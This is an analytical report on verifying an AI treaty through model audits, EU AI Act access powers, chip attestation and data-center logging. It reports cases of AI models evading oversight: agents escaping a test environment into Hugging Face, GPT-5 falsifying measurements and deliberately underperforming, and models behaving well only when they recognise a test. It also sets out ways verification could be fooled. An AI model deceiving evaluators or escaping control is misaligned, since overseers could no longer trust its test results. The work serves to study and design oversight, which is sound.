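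Customers could use such a test today, but it would be much less useful for a treaty, because a state has no reason to substitute models at random. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that recognise test queries and treat them differently, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic. If an operator sends every query from the verifier to the declared model, it will correctly pass the test, but the verifier will only learn which model answered its 300 questions.

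The auditor also needs a copy of the model, which no government would give a rival. A commitment to the weights, made when training ends, could avoid this problem. Months later, the developer loads the file onto a computer that both sides trust, such as one in the neutral data center that Harack proposes, and the verifier checks it against the commitment. The computer then scores answers that the verifier has collected through the public interface. If the answers fit the model, the verifier has linked the public service to one file without taking a copy.

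The commitment check can reject a model whose answers have hardly changed. Operators often round the weights to make a model cheaper to run, a step called quantization, and the rounded file no longer matches the commitment. An agreement would therefore have to list the permitted versions and require a commitment to each. The statistical comparison has the opposite weakness, because it could easily miss a model that behaves differently only when a prompt contains a secret phrase.

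The same weights can also be used in systems of very different ability. A modest model can become a powerful agent once it has tools and a lasting memory, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training*, a study of how governments might regulate AI after training. The developer would therefore have to commit to the software that provides the tools and memory too. A developer that had trained two models could also commit to the weaker one and pass every check described so far. Signed statements from the chips about what they are running would help, if the verifier could trust the chips.

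### Models that stay inside

A query reaches whatever model the operator has connected to the interface, so it can't show how many other models the operator has or what the staff do with them. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody could have learned of this by questioning ChatGPT.

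Companies sometimes show outsiders their unreleased models. In a pilot exercise in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That is far more than a customer sees, but testing the models a company supplies can't establish that it has no better one. A state that wanted to hide a model would not submit it for testing, and the verifier would have to find it by other means, such as accounting for all the computing at the site or hearing from someone who worked on the model.

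### Models that recognise a test

Even if the operator doesn't interfere, the model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result. Suppose a model sabotages 2% of the tasks it takes to be real and none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten, an evaluator who runs 500 tests should expect one case of sabotage instead of ten, and has a 37% chance of seeing none.

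In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied how to train models not to scheme, or covertly work against their developers. The models often became more aware of being evaluated, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, and this can suppress visible scheming without changing a model's aims. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, by Apollo Research, reports that GPT-5 sometimes submitted falsified measurements to auditors to avoid a regulatory violation, and sometimes deliberately did badly in a test to keep an ability it would otherwise have lost. It did such things less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users,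 according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

These scenarios were mostly artificial and don't establish how often a model would deceive a treaty inspector, but they do make a clean result hard to interpret. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make sure test results mean much outside the settings tested. A government could also train a model to behave well whenever it detected a verifier. The verifier would see the same good behaviour in either case.

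Deeper access helps somewhat. If the developer shares the model's chain of thought, evaluators can read it for signs that the model suspects a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and whether the models could tell a test from real use. The researchers had the full chain of thought for the three Anthropic models but not for GPT-5. If the logs are trustworthy, evaluators can also study records of ordinary work, during which the model had less reason to suspect a test.

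According to The Indian Express, China's national cybersecurity standards committee also lists models that deceive evaluators as a risk, though only in voluntary guidance. Such deception would be a natural subject for joint US-China research, since neither government gains when models fool its evaluators.

### What the EU can demand

Until recently, European officials had to rely on AI companies to grant access to their models voluntarily. By May 2026, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access to it, while OpenAI had volunteered access to a different model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models.

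*Article 92* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, lets the Commission request access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is an interface through which programs send queries. The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model only after consulting a board of member states, either to check compliance with the Act when the company's documents haven't settled the question or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. Under *Article 101*, a company that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

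Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026), access to a model may include its weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that employees have. The Commission can also require the company to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, which would make it harder for the company to study the tests and prepare for the next round.

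The AI Office has so far used a milder power, the formal request for information. It sent its first requests on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some covered security and independent evaluations, and others went to more than thirty companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. An Article 92 evaluation could follow if the answers are inadequate, but none appears to have become public by early December.

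The Act is also weakest in the areas where a treaty would need the most help. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as the annotated text from the Future of Life Institute shows. Ansari cites legal work concluding that the Act covers most AI systems deployed inside a company, but adds that nobody has worked out what the resulting duties mean in practice. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

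### What Anthropic and OpenAI have granted

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then made a similar promise. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture.

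Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, looks stronger. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly that it considers them excessive. METR can't see customer data or legal advice. By default, it also can't see the models' architecture, because it may also work for competitors. A treaty verifier needs to work out how much computing a training run took, which would be difficult without knowing the architecture.

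These terms were hard to get. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November that let them see much less than an employee can. Apollo has six people there for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi. METR may set its own priorities, but only within a single large training run. Apollo may speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved, and none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise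 State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Infobae reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because they are unfavourable, but may withhold them for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Evaluators will struggle to tell which reason applied without seeing the withheld data.

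OpenAI had also dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to tell an evaluator where to look.

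### When a state refuses

The EU has leverage over Anthropic and OpenAI because they want to sell in Europe. The Commission can fine them and, in urgent cases, keep a model off the market while it investigates. But this leverage has political limits. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

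None of this works on a government that keeps a model for its own use. The AI Act counts a public authority as a provider if it puts a model on the market, but an intelligence agency would have no reason to do that. A government has no turnover to fine, and no court can order it to give inspectors access. It can also forbid its companies to cooperate, classify the weights, and prosecute an engineer who talks to the verifier. Its police, who might investigate a company for showing regulators a decoy model, could help the government do the same.

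Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already run, but Ansari rated none adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgments, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The conclusion also fits experience with companies, where evaluators have depended on the developer to tell them which models exist and to run the right one.

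Remote access would be most useful to a state that wants to prove something about a model it has declared. Such a state could commit to the weights, let a neutral computer run the agreed tests, and show that its public service uses the same file. A reluctant state could close the verifier's account, or keep it open and let the verifier continue testing a model that no longer matters.

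## Whether signals from AI chips can be trusted

If a verifier can't trust the operator to connect the right model, it could check the chips the model runs on. Recent AI chips hold a secret key and can sign statements about themselves, and data center owners already use these statements to find altered or outdated equipment. The US Congress is close to passing a law that could spread the use of a related technique for catching chip smugglers. But data center owners want the check to work, and smugglers have few resources compared with a government. A state that owns the chips and wants to break an agreement has far more ways to interfere with them.

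### How attestation works

Attestation takes five steps:

1. During manufacture, the maker puts a different private key into each chip. It also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to one of its chips.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that the maker signed its firmware, then hashes the firmware and its settings. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The verifier sends a challenge, which is a large random number that nobody has used before.
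4. The chip signs the challenge and the measurements together and sends them back. Because the number is new, the operator can't replay an answer from last month, when the firmware was still in order.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate, and the measurements against the maker's list of approved firmware.

Nvidia offers this kind of check in Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring service for data centers. A program on the customer's servers collects the signed measurements and sends them to another Nvidia service, which compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the older Hopper chips, including the H100, but without attestation.

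A pass means that someone in control of a genuine chip's key has just signed a statement listing approved firmware. It doesn't show what the chip has been computing, because the same firmware can support a chatbot or a forbidden training run. To show that, the hardware would also have to measure the programs and data it works on, inside a sealed-off area that the owner's other software can't read or change. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey of the engineering behind such proposals, Ansari judges that this needs more research before a treaty could rely on it. In the work Ansari reviewed, the sealed area covered a single chip, while a large training run uses thousands. Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would support more.

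Each part of the process depends on something the verifier has to trust:

| Part of the process | What the verifier has to trust | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Key and certificate | The maker | It certifies keys that are not in any chip |
| Measurement | The firmware that starts first and measures the rest | It reports approved hashes for altered software |
| Signed reply | The physical enclosure that keeps the key in the chip | An ordinary computer replies with a copied key |
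| Comparison | Whoever lists the approved firmware and runs the check | The approved firmware has a hidden function |

A company that buys chips from Nvidia has to trust Nvidia anyway, so it loses little by letting Nvidia run the check. Between rival states, having to trust the chip maker is a serious problem. If China wanted to verify American data centers, it would have to accept certificates from an American company, which the US government might order to issue false ones. American verifiers would have the same difficulty with chips from Huawei. Some designs are therefore meant to work without chips that both sides trust, by checking the work from outside the chip.

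### What a delay shows

The reply time also puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the verifier's server. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the signed reply arrives 10 ms after the verifier sent the challenge, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip can be no more than 1,000 km away.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Suppose the verifier has a server in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least about 20 ms. A reply from Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, could take as little as 3 ms, though cable detours and network equipment might raise that to 8 ms. The verifier would then know only that the chip was within 800 km, which is enough to rule out China.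 If the reply took 25 ms, the chip could be in Hainan, or in Kuala Lumpur with a poor connection.

The method therefore gives only a maximum distance. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Each millisecond the chip spends computing its signature also adds 100 km to the possible distance, unless the verifier can safely subtract that time. Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance measured from each one. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years, and according to Transformer, engineers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips.

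The delay, however, shows where the key is, which may not be where the chip is. If a state copied a chip's key to a small computer in Kuala Lumpur, the replies would arrive on time while the chip worked in Beijing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for tracking chips, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than purpose-built hardware, but adds that a large smuggling operation would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

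The time needed to extract keys is a serious obstacle for smugglers but a smaller one for states. If a laboratory needed a full day to extract each key, extracting 32,000 would take it 88 years. A hundred such laboratories would need less than eleven months, which would be too slow for a government that needed the keys quickly but manageable for one that planned ahead.

A treaty would also need more precise locations than export controls do. US officials mostly want to know whether a chip is in China, but a verifier may need to know whether it is still in the declared building or in a hidden one 50 km away. That distance changes the signal's round-trip time by half a millisecond, which ordinary network congestion could easily account for. The verifier would need the host's permission to have a server installed in or beside the data center, and would have to know the signing time to within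 a small fraction of a millisecond.

### The owner has the chip

Chips used to verify a treaty must be secure against their own owner, whereas most computer security protects the owner from outsiders. The owner can work on a chip for months unobserved, and can destroy a hundred chips while learning how to break into another.

Chip companies designed their protections for situations other than verification, such as a bank renting chips from a cloud company. The bank wants to keep its data from other customers and from the cloud company's own software, but it doesn't usually expect the cloud company to take the hardware apart. These systems generally aren't meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks, according to Ansari, who draws on a paper from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. A RAND report that Ansari quotes found that the security features of the H100, a GPU (the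 type of chip most AI companies use), "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Researchers with physical access have already defeated commercial protections of this kind.

Current AI chips were not designed to resist attacks by their owners, but a treaty that relied on them would need them to do so. Software updates help only partly. A maker can fix faulty firmware remotely and revoke the certificate of a key it knows someone has copied, but it can't get the copy back, and it may never learn that a key was copied.

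How much this matters depends on who is attacking, and Ansari distinguishes three levels of attacker. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly tamper with software, and existing features can in principle stop much of that. Well-funded criminal or other non-state groups could physically attack selected chips. States with specialised laboratories could defeat the protections of individual chips, but Ansari thinks doing so for thousands of chips would be economically implausible, even for them.

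Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious danger from a state. Someone who altered the design, or the chips at the factory, could put the same hidden weakness into every chip in a production run. This would cost very little per chip and make the 88 years of laboratory work unnecessary.

### The tools a treaty needs most

Ansari rates twenty mechanisms by how ready they are and how well they would suit four settings, from self-regulation by companies to a treaty with many members. Domestic regulators can already use many of them, such as cloud companies' records of which customers use which chips and for how long. But the mechanisms a treaty needs most tend to be the least mature. These include meters inside chips, proof that a training run took place as described, and switches that stop an unlicensed chip.

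A meter would count the operations a chip performs, which a verifier of a 10^26 FLOP limit wants to know. H100 chips already have counters that could do this, but their designers intended them for finding faults, and someone could tamper with them through the firmware. Ansari considers metering the cheapest option and the weakest against a hostile owner.

A stronger design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or half a percent of an H100's transistors. Ansari suspects that this won't be enough once designers add protection against physical attack. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. The processor monitors all data going in and out, and erases its secrets if anyone breaks in. As of April 2026, nobody had manufactured either design or tested it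 against physical attack.

Ansari cites an estimate that chips with such features would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If the work had started in April 2026, they would be in wide use between late 2031 and early 2034. Governments can impose these features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects that period to end around 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. Estimates of engineering time alone, such as some researchers' estimate of two years for a secure device, don't include how long the old chips stay in use.

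Physical inspection and rough power monitoring are important exceptions to this gap. Ansari rates both as ready now and well suited to a treaty, which supports MIRI's case for starting with inspectors. These ratings are one author's reading of published work, so secret research by companies or governments could be further along.

### Tamper-evident chips

Ansari thinks tamper-evident chips would be enough for a treaty, even if they aren't tamper-proof. Tampering would leave traces that someone could find later, much as the seals nuclear inspectors use are meant to show when somebody has opened a container. A state could still open a chip, but it would risk being caught.

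That risk increases with the size of the violation. Suppose a site has 40,000 chips and the government alters 32,000 of them to report less computing than they do. An inspector who examines five chips at random would miss all the altered ones about once in 3,000 visits. If the government altered only 400, the inspector would need to examine about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one, but 400 chips would be of little use for a large training run.

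The calculation assumes that the inspector gets in, chooses the chips freely and can recognise an altered one. A government with a week's warning could swap in clean chips. Recognising an alteration may require cutting a chip open, which destroys it, and Ansari cites work on AI auditing that describes checks at this level as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". A government could also report the chips it has opened as broken and throw them away, so a registry would have to account for every chip until it is destroyed. If the maker had put the same weakness into every chip, the inspector would find no traces.

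The verifier also has to consider the cost of being wrong, because a worn connector or a careless repair could look like tampering. 

### Nvidia and the smugglers

These techniques are coming into use because of chip smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite US export controls. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025, provides attestation and can show which country a chip is in. *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (Exame, 2026) reports that Nvidia can estimate the country from the time a chip takes to communicate with the company's servers.

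At first, customers could choose whether to install Nvidia's monitoring software. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that this made it a poor defence against smuggling, since anyone with something to hide could decline. In November 2026, Nvidia began to require new cloud partners in Southeast Asia to install it. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds". It also announced that the software covered more than 100,000 chips, which is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers are thought to have moved in two years.

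Even so, the new rule gives Nvidia only limited information. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the software lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips when the US Commerce Department audits them, but Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from every customer before the rule took effect. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has not given a timetable or the exact method for checking locations in audits.

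The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would turn some of this into law. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, has since claimed that Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

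The bill would make the Commerce Department require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence act. It was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

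Verification need not involve any signal from a chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) listed regular on-site audits and company certifications as alternatives to timed replies from chips, and Newsroom America describes a similar choice in the current bill. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research center, found timed replies the cheapest of the three, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

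### The dispute over backdoors

The Chinese government worries that these verification features could also serve as backdoors, hidden ways for outsiders to get into the chips or shut them down. Its main cybersecurity regulator has summoned Nvidia for questioning about the features, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*.

Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It says that Fleet Intelligence only observes, that customers install it themselves, and that anyone can read the code of the program that runs on their servers. Reading that code can show what the program does, but not what is in the chip. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a Chinese engineer could look for a backdoor for years, find nothing, and still be unsure whether there is one.

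Some American critics have related concerns. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a failed American plan from the 1990s for encrypted phones that the government could tap. It also raises doubts that location checks would work reliably at scale. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece, predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their own chips as free of tracking.

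The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, claims that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring them. According to Infobae, Foster plans a stricter bill for next year, under which each advanced chip would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. If Washington controlled the licences, it could stop chips in other countries by refusing to renew their licences. Beijing would then have good reason to see today's location checks as a first step towards that power.

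A treaty could reduce the suspicion by using hardware that both sides designed together. Ansari describes a proposal to build the sealed processor from published designs, which engineers from any country could examine. They would still have to confirm that the factory had followed the designs and that nobody had altered the processor on the way to the data center.

### What still takes a visit

If a chip's owner is a company without a specialised laboratory, a verifier can remotely confirm that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, and often which country it is in. If the chip stops responding, the verifier at least knows which customer to visit.

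Chips that never reply may be too old for attestation, come from another maker, or sit in a building with no outside connection. Signals from 8,000 chips can't show that there are no others in the next room, so someone has to go in and count the chips.

Counting hardware can also fail to reveal smuggling. In a case from March 2026, US prosecutors alleged that smugglers had used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame. The prosecutors also alleged that about $510 million of equipment had gone to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, quickly enough to fall between two quarterly visits. Attestation would help expose replicas, because an inspector could pick a server, send it a new challenge and wait for the signature, which an empty case couldn't produce. The inspector would have to be standing next to the server, though, or the reply could come from a real chip somewhere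 else.

Video might replace some visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the American think tank IAPS, considers video walkthroughs directed by a remote auditor, but warns that an operator could stage them or fake the footage with AI. It recommends on-site inspection mainly for high-risk exports because of the cost. Under a treaty between rivals, most large data centers would probably count as high-risk. Inspectors would also have to install the nearby servers, examine chips for tampering and collect the ones reported as broken. Even Nvidia, which has the chipmaker's keys and can write the firmware, plans to keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

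## What logs can prove about a data center's work

Inspectors can count a site's chips and confirm that they are genuine without learning what the chips did over the last ninety days. Data centers already keep logs that could show this, because their management software records which chips ran each job, when the job started and how long it took. But the operator writes these logs, and under a treaty they could be evidence against the operator.

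Suppose again that a site has 40,000 chips and 32,000 of them are secretly training a model. The operator can write false entries that show those chips answering questions, or it can leave the work out and list the chips as idle. A commitment prevents neither, but it forces the operator to fix its account before learning what the verifier will ask. The designs below build on this by tying the record to something the operator can't easily fake and having the verifier check random parts of the record.

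### Snapshots of the weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed tying the record to the model's weights. Firmware on each chip would freeze the chip at random moments, about once every ten days on average, and copy the part of the model in its memory. The operator would keep the copy, and the chip would either store a hash of it for inspectors to collect or sign the hash and send it to a server the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because otherwise the operator could load weights from a permitted model just before each snapshot.

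The weights can serve as a fingerprint because training is almost deterministic. The same starting weights, settings and data, in the same order, produce very nearly the same final weights. Even a small part of a model can take so many different values that a different run is very unlikely to produce the same ones. The operator would therefore have to provide a training transcript for every snapshot, with the settings, the data in order, and checkpoints (copies of the full weights saved along the way). To lie about the run, the operator would need a false transcript that leads to the same snapshot.

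Repeating the whole run to check the transcript would take as much computing as the run itself. Shavit instead adapted proof-of-learning, a method other researchers had proposed for settling who owns a model. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one in each pair, repeats the training steps in between, and checks whether the result is close to the later one. The check would run on a small cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the verifier never sees the data.

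Inspectors would examine only a sample of the chips, to collect hashes and look for tampering. Shavit calculates that for an operator with 100,000 chips and a limit of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, inspecting about 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of at least twice the limit within a month of its end. A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit would not prove a violation, since the operator could have stopped there.

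Shavit presented the scheme as a set of unsolved problems, and the hardest is probably forgery. A crude forger could falsely claim that a snapshot shows a model's random starting weights, before any training. An agreement could prevent this by requiring every run to generate its starting weights from a short seed with a known formula. But by 2023, researchers had fooled the original proof-of-learning check with better forgeries. A state would have advantages that those researchers lacked, because it would know the true transcript and might use more computing power on the forgery than on the run.

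Shavit suggests making the operator commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights a snapshot will capture. It isn't clear how to do this for newer training methods in which the model trains on answers it writes itself, since those answers don't exist in advance.

The scheme also needs firmware to keep working as intended inside chips the operator owns, so it has all the difficulties of attestation. Some later designs avoid relying on this firmware by collecting the evidence outside the chips.

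### Copying the traffic

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes one of these designs in detail. Cankaya published the untested draft partly so that engineers and security experts would point out its mistakes. The design assumes two rival states that have the best hackers in the world and don't trust each other's chips.

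The design divides a data center into units, which could be as small as a few hundred AI chips each. A unit may communicate with the outside only through connections fitted with a network tap. For a single customer's question, the process goes like this:

1. The question arrives over the connection and the answer goes back the same way. The tap copies both, along with everything else that passes.
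2. The tap hashes the copied data in small batches. It has no software to attack, and it makes no attempt to work out where the question ends and the answer begins.
3. Only the hashes leave the building. The operator's equipment first receives and resends them, to erase anything hidden in the timing or brightness of the light. A splitter, which can be as simple as glass fibers fused together, lets both sides see the same signal, and both store the hashes.
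4. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap has sent nothing else.
5. The operator keeps the traffic itself, along with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
6. Later, perhaps much later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them over a one-way link.
7. The operator passes the data to a sealed environment inside the data center, with whatever is needed to repeat the work. At least three computers there, one each for the operator, the verifier and a third party, check the data against the hashes, run the computation again and judge whether the rules allowed it.
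8. If the computers agree, they release a verdict and as little else as possible.

The fast AI chips that repeat the computation can come from anywhere, because the verifier doesn't need to trust them. A much simpler computer that the verifier does trust gives a chip the input but not the output the operator recorded, then compares the two outputs itself. A rigged chip can't fake a match because it never receives the recorded output.

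The main improvement over an ordinary log is that the operator no longer decides what goes into it. The operator can't swap the traffic afterwards, and it fails the check if it can't or won't produce the data behind a hash. If it unplugs the tap, the hashes stop arriving. A state could still obstruct the system in these ways, but the verifier would know that evidence was missing.

However, the design needs a lot of access to the building. Cankaya assumes that somebody continuously monitors who enters and leaves, which devices they touch, the cables to the taps, the outer perimeter, and any suspicious radio signals or sounds from the servers. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the optical parts, if necessary in a laboratory. Without these precautions, the operator could lay a second cable around the tap, or an employee could walk out with a trained model on a disk. The verifier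 could choose and check items from abroad, but only while the host let guards and inspectors in.

Even with guards, some hidden communication may get through, such as by radio or along the power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping this below a few kilobits per second is far more achievable than stopping it completely. At one kilobit per second, the two terabytes of weights in a trillion-weight model would take about 500 years to send out, while a three-kilobyte written answer would take 24 seconds. The limit would therefore do much more to stop a state from using a secretly trained model elsewhere than to stop it from secretly querying one that stays inside.

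Several parts of the system don't exist yet. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has built a hardwired version of the device that would strip hidden messages from ordinary network traffic, although researchers have built one based on a programmable switch. It is also unclear how much of a unit's traffic is unrelated to AI, such as engineers logging in, and whether an operator could account for all of it. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, but these are targets, not estimates.

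### What random checks can rule out

The sealed environment doesn't have to repeat much of the work. Suppose that a share p of the logged work breaks the rules, and the verifier checks n items at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − p of landing on permitted work, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^n. The verifier wants to know how large p could be and still leave a 5% chance of a completely clean result:

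(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If 300 checks find nothing, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the work was in violation, whatever the size of the data center. After 10,000 clean checks, that limit falls to 0.03%.

These shares can be converted into FLOP. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for ninety days, together they perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. One percent of that is 3.1 × 10^24, about a thirtieth of a 10^26 limit, and 0.03% is 9.3 × 10^22. A single hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take up a third of the site's work, so the verifier would need only eight clean checks to rule it out. If the verifier drew its sample from 3 million chips across a country, the same run would make up only about 1% of the work, and the verifier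 would need about 280 clean checks.

So few checks are enough only under conditions that a cheating operator would try to undermine. First, the verifier has to sample entries in proportion to the computation each one used. Suppose a log has ten million entries, and a forbidden run accounts for a third of the computation but only a thousand entries. A verifier that picked 300 entries with equal chances would have a 3% chance of hitting the run even once. The verifier also has to confirm the size of each job it samples from, because the operator reports the sizes and could list a training job as something small.

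A check must also detect any violation in the item it examines. If half the checks of forged items miss the forgery, the verifier needs twice as many checks for the same assurance. The operator must not be able to predict which items the verifier will choose. Finally, the log has to include all the work. If it leaves out the work of 32,000 of the 40,000 chips, 300 clean checks provide evidence about only the remaining 8,000.

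### Running the work again

Both Shavit's scheme and Cankaya's depend on re-execution, running a recorded computation again to see whether it gives the recorded result. It is much easier to re-run the computation behind a model's answers than to re-run its training.

A verifier can check each answer separately, using the model's weights, the question and a record of any random choices. Producing an answer takes roughly two operations per weight for each word fragment. A trillion-weight model needs about 2 × 10^15 operations for an answer of 1,000 fragments, which takes one chip five seconds.

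In training, each step depends on all the steps before it. Suppose a run of 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP consists of a million steps. Each step takes about 10^20 operations, or 71 hours of one chip's time, and the verifier can start repeating only from a checkpoint. How often the operator saves one makes a great difference:

| Steps between checkpoints | Storage for the weights alone | Time to repeat one interval on 100 chips |
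|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000,000 terabytes | 43 minutes |
| 100 | 20,000 terabytes | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 2,000 terabytes | 1 month |

Training is also harder to monitor with taps. A unit of a few hundred chips can run a model that answers questions without help from other units, but the chips in a large training run constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Either the monitored boundary has to enclose the whole cluster, or the taps have to work on the very fast links inside it. Cankaya thinks taps on those links would probably have to sample the traffic. The engineering company Amodo Design is studying whether ordinary optical splitters can work at those speeds.

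A state that hides a training run has to log it as something else, most naturally as answers to customers. The verifier would then re-run those supposed answers, which is easier than repeating training steps. It would have to repeat training steps mainly to check declared runs, for example to confirm their size or what data they used.

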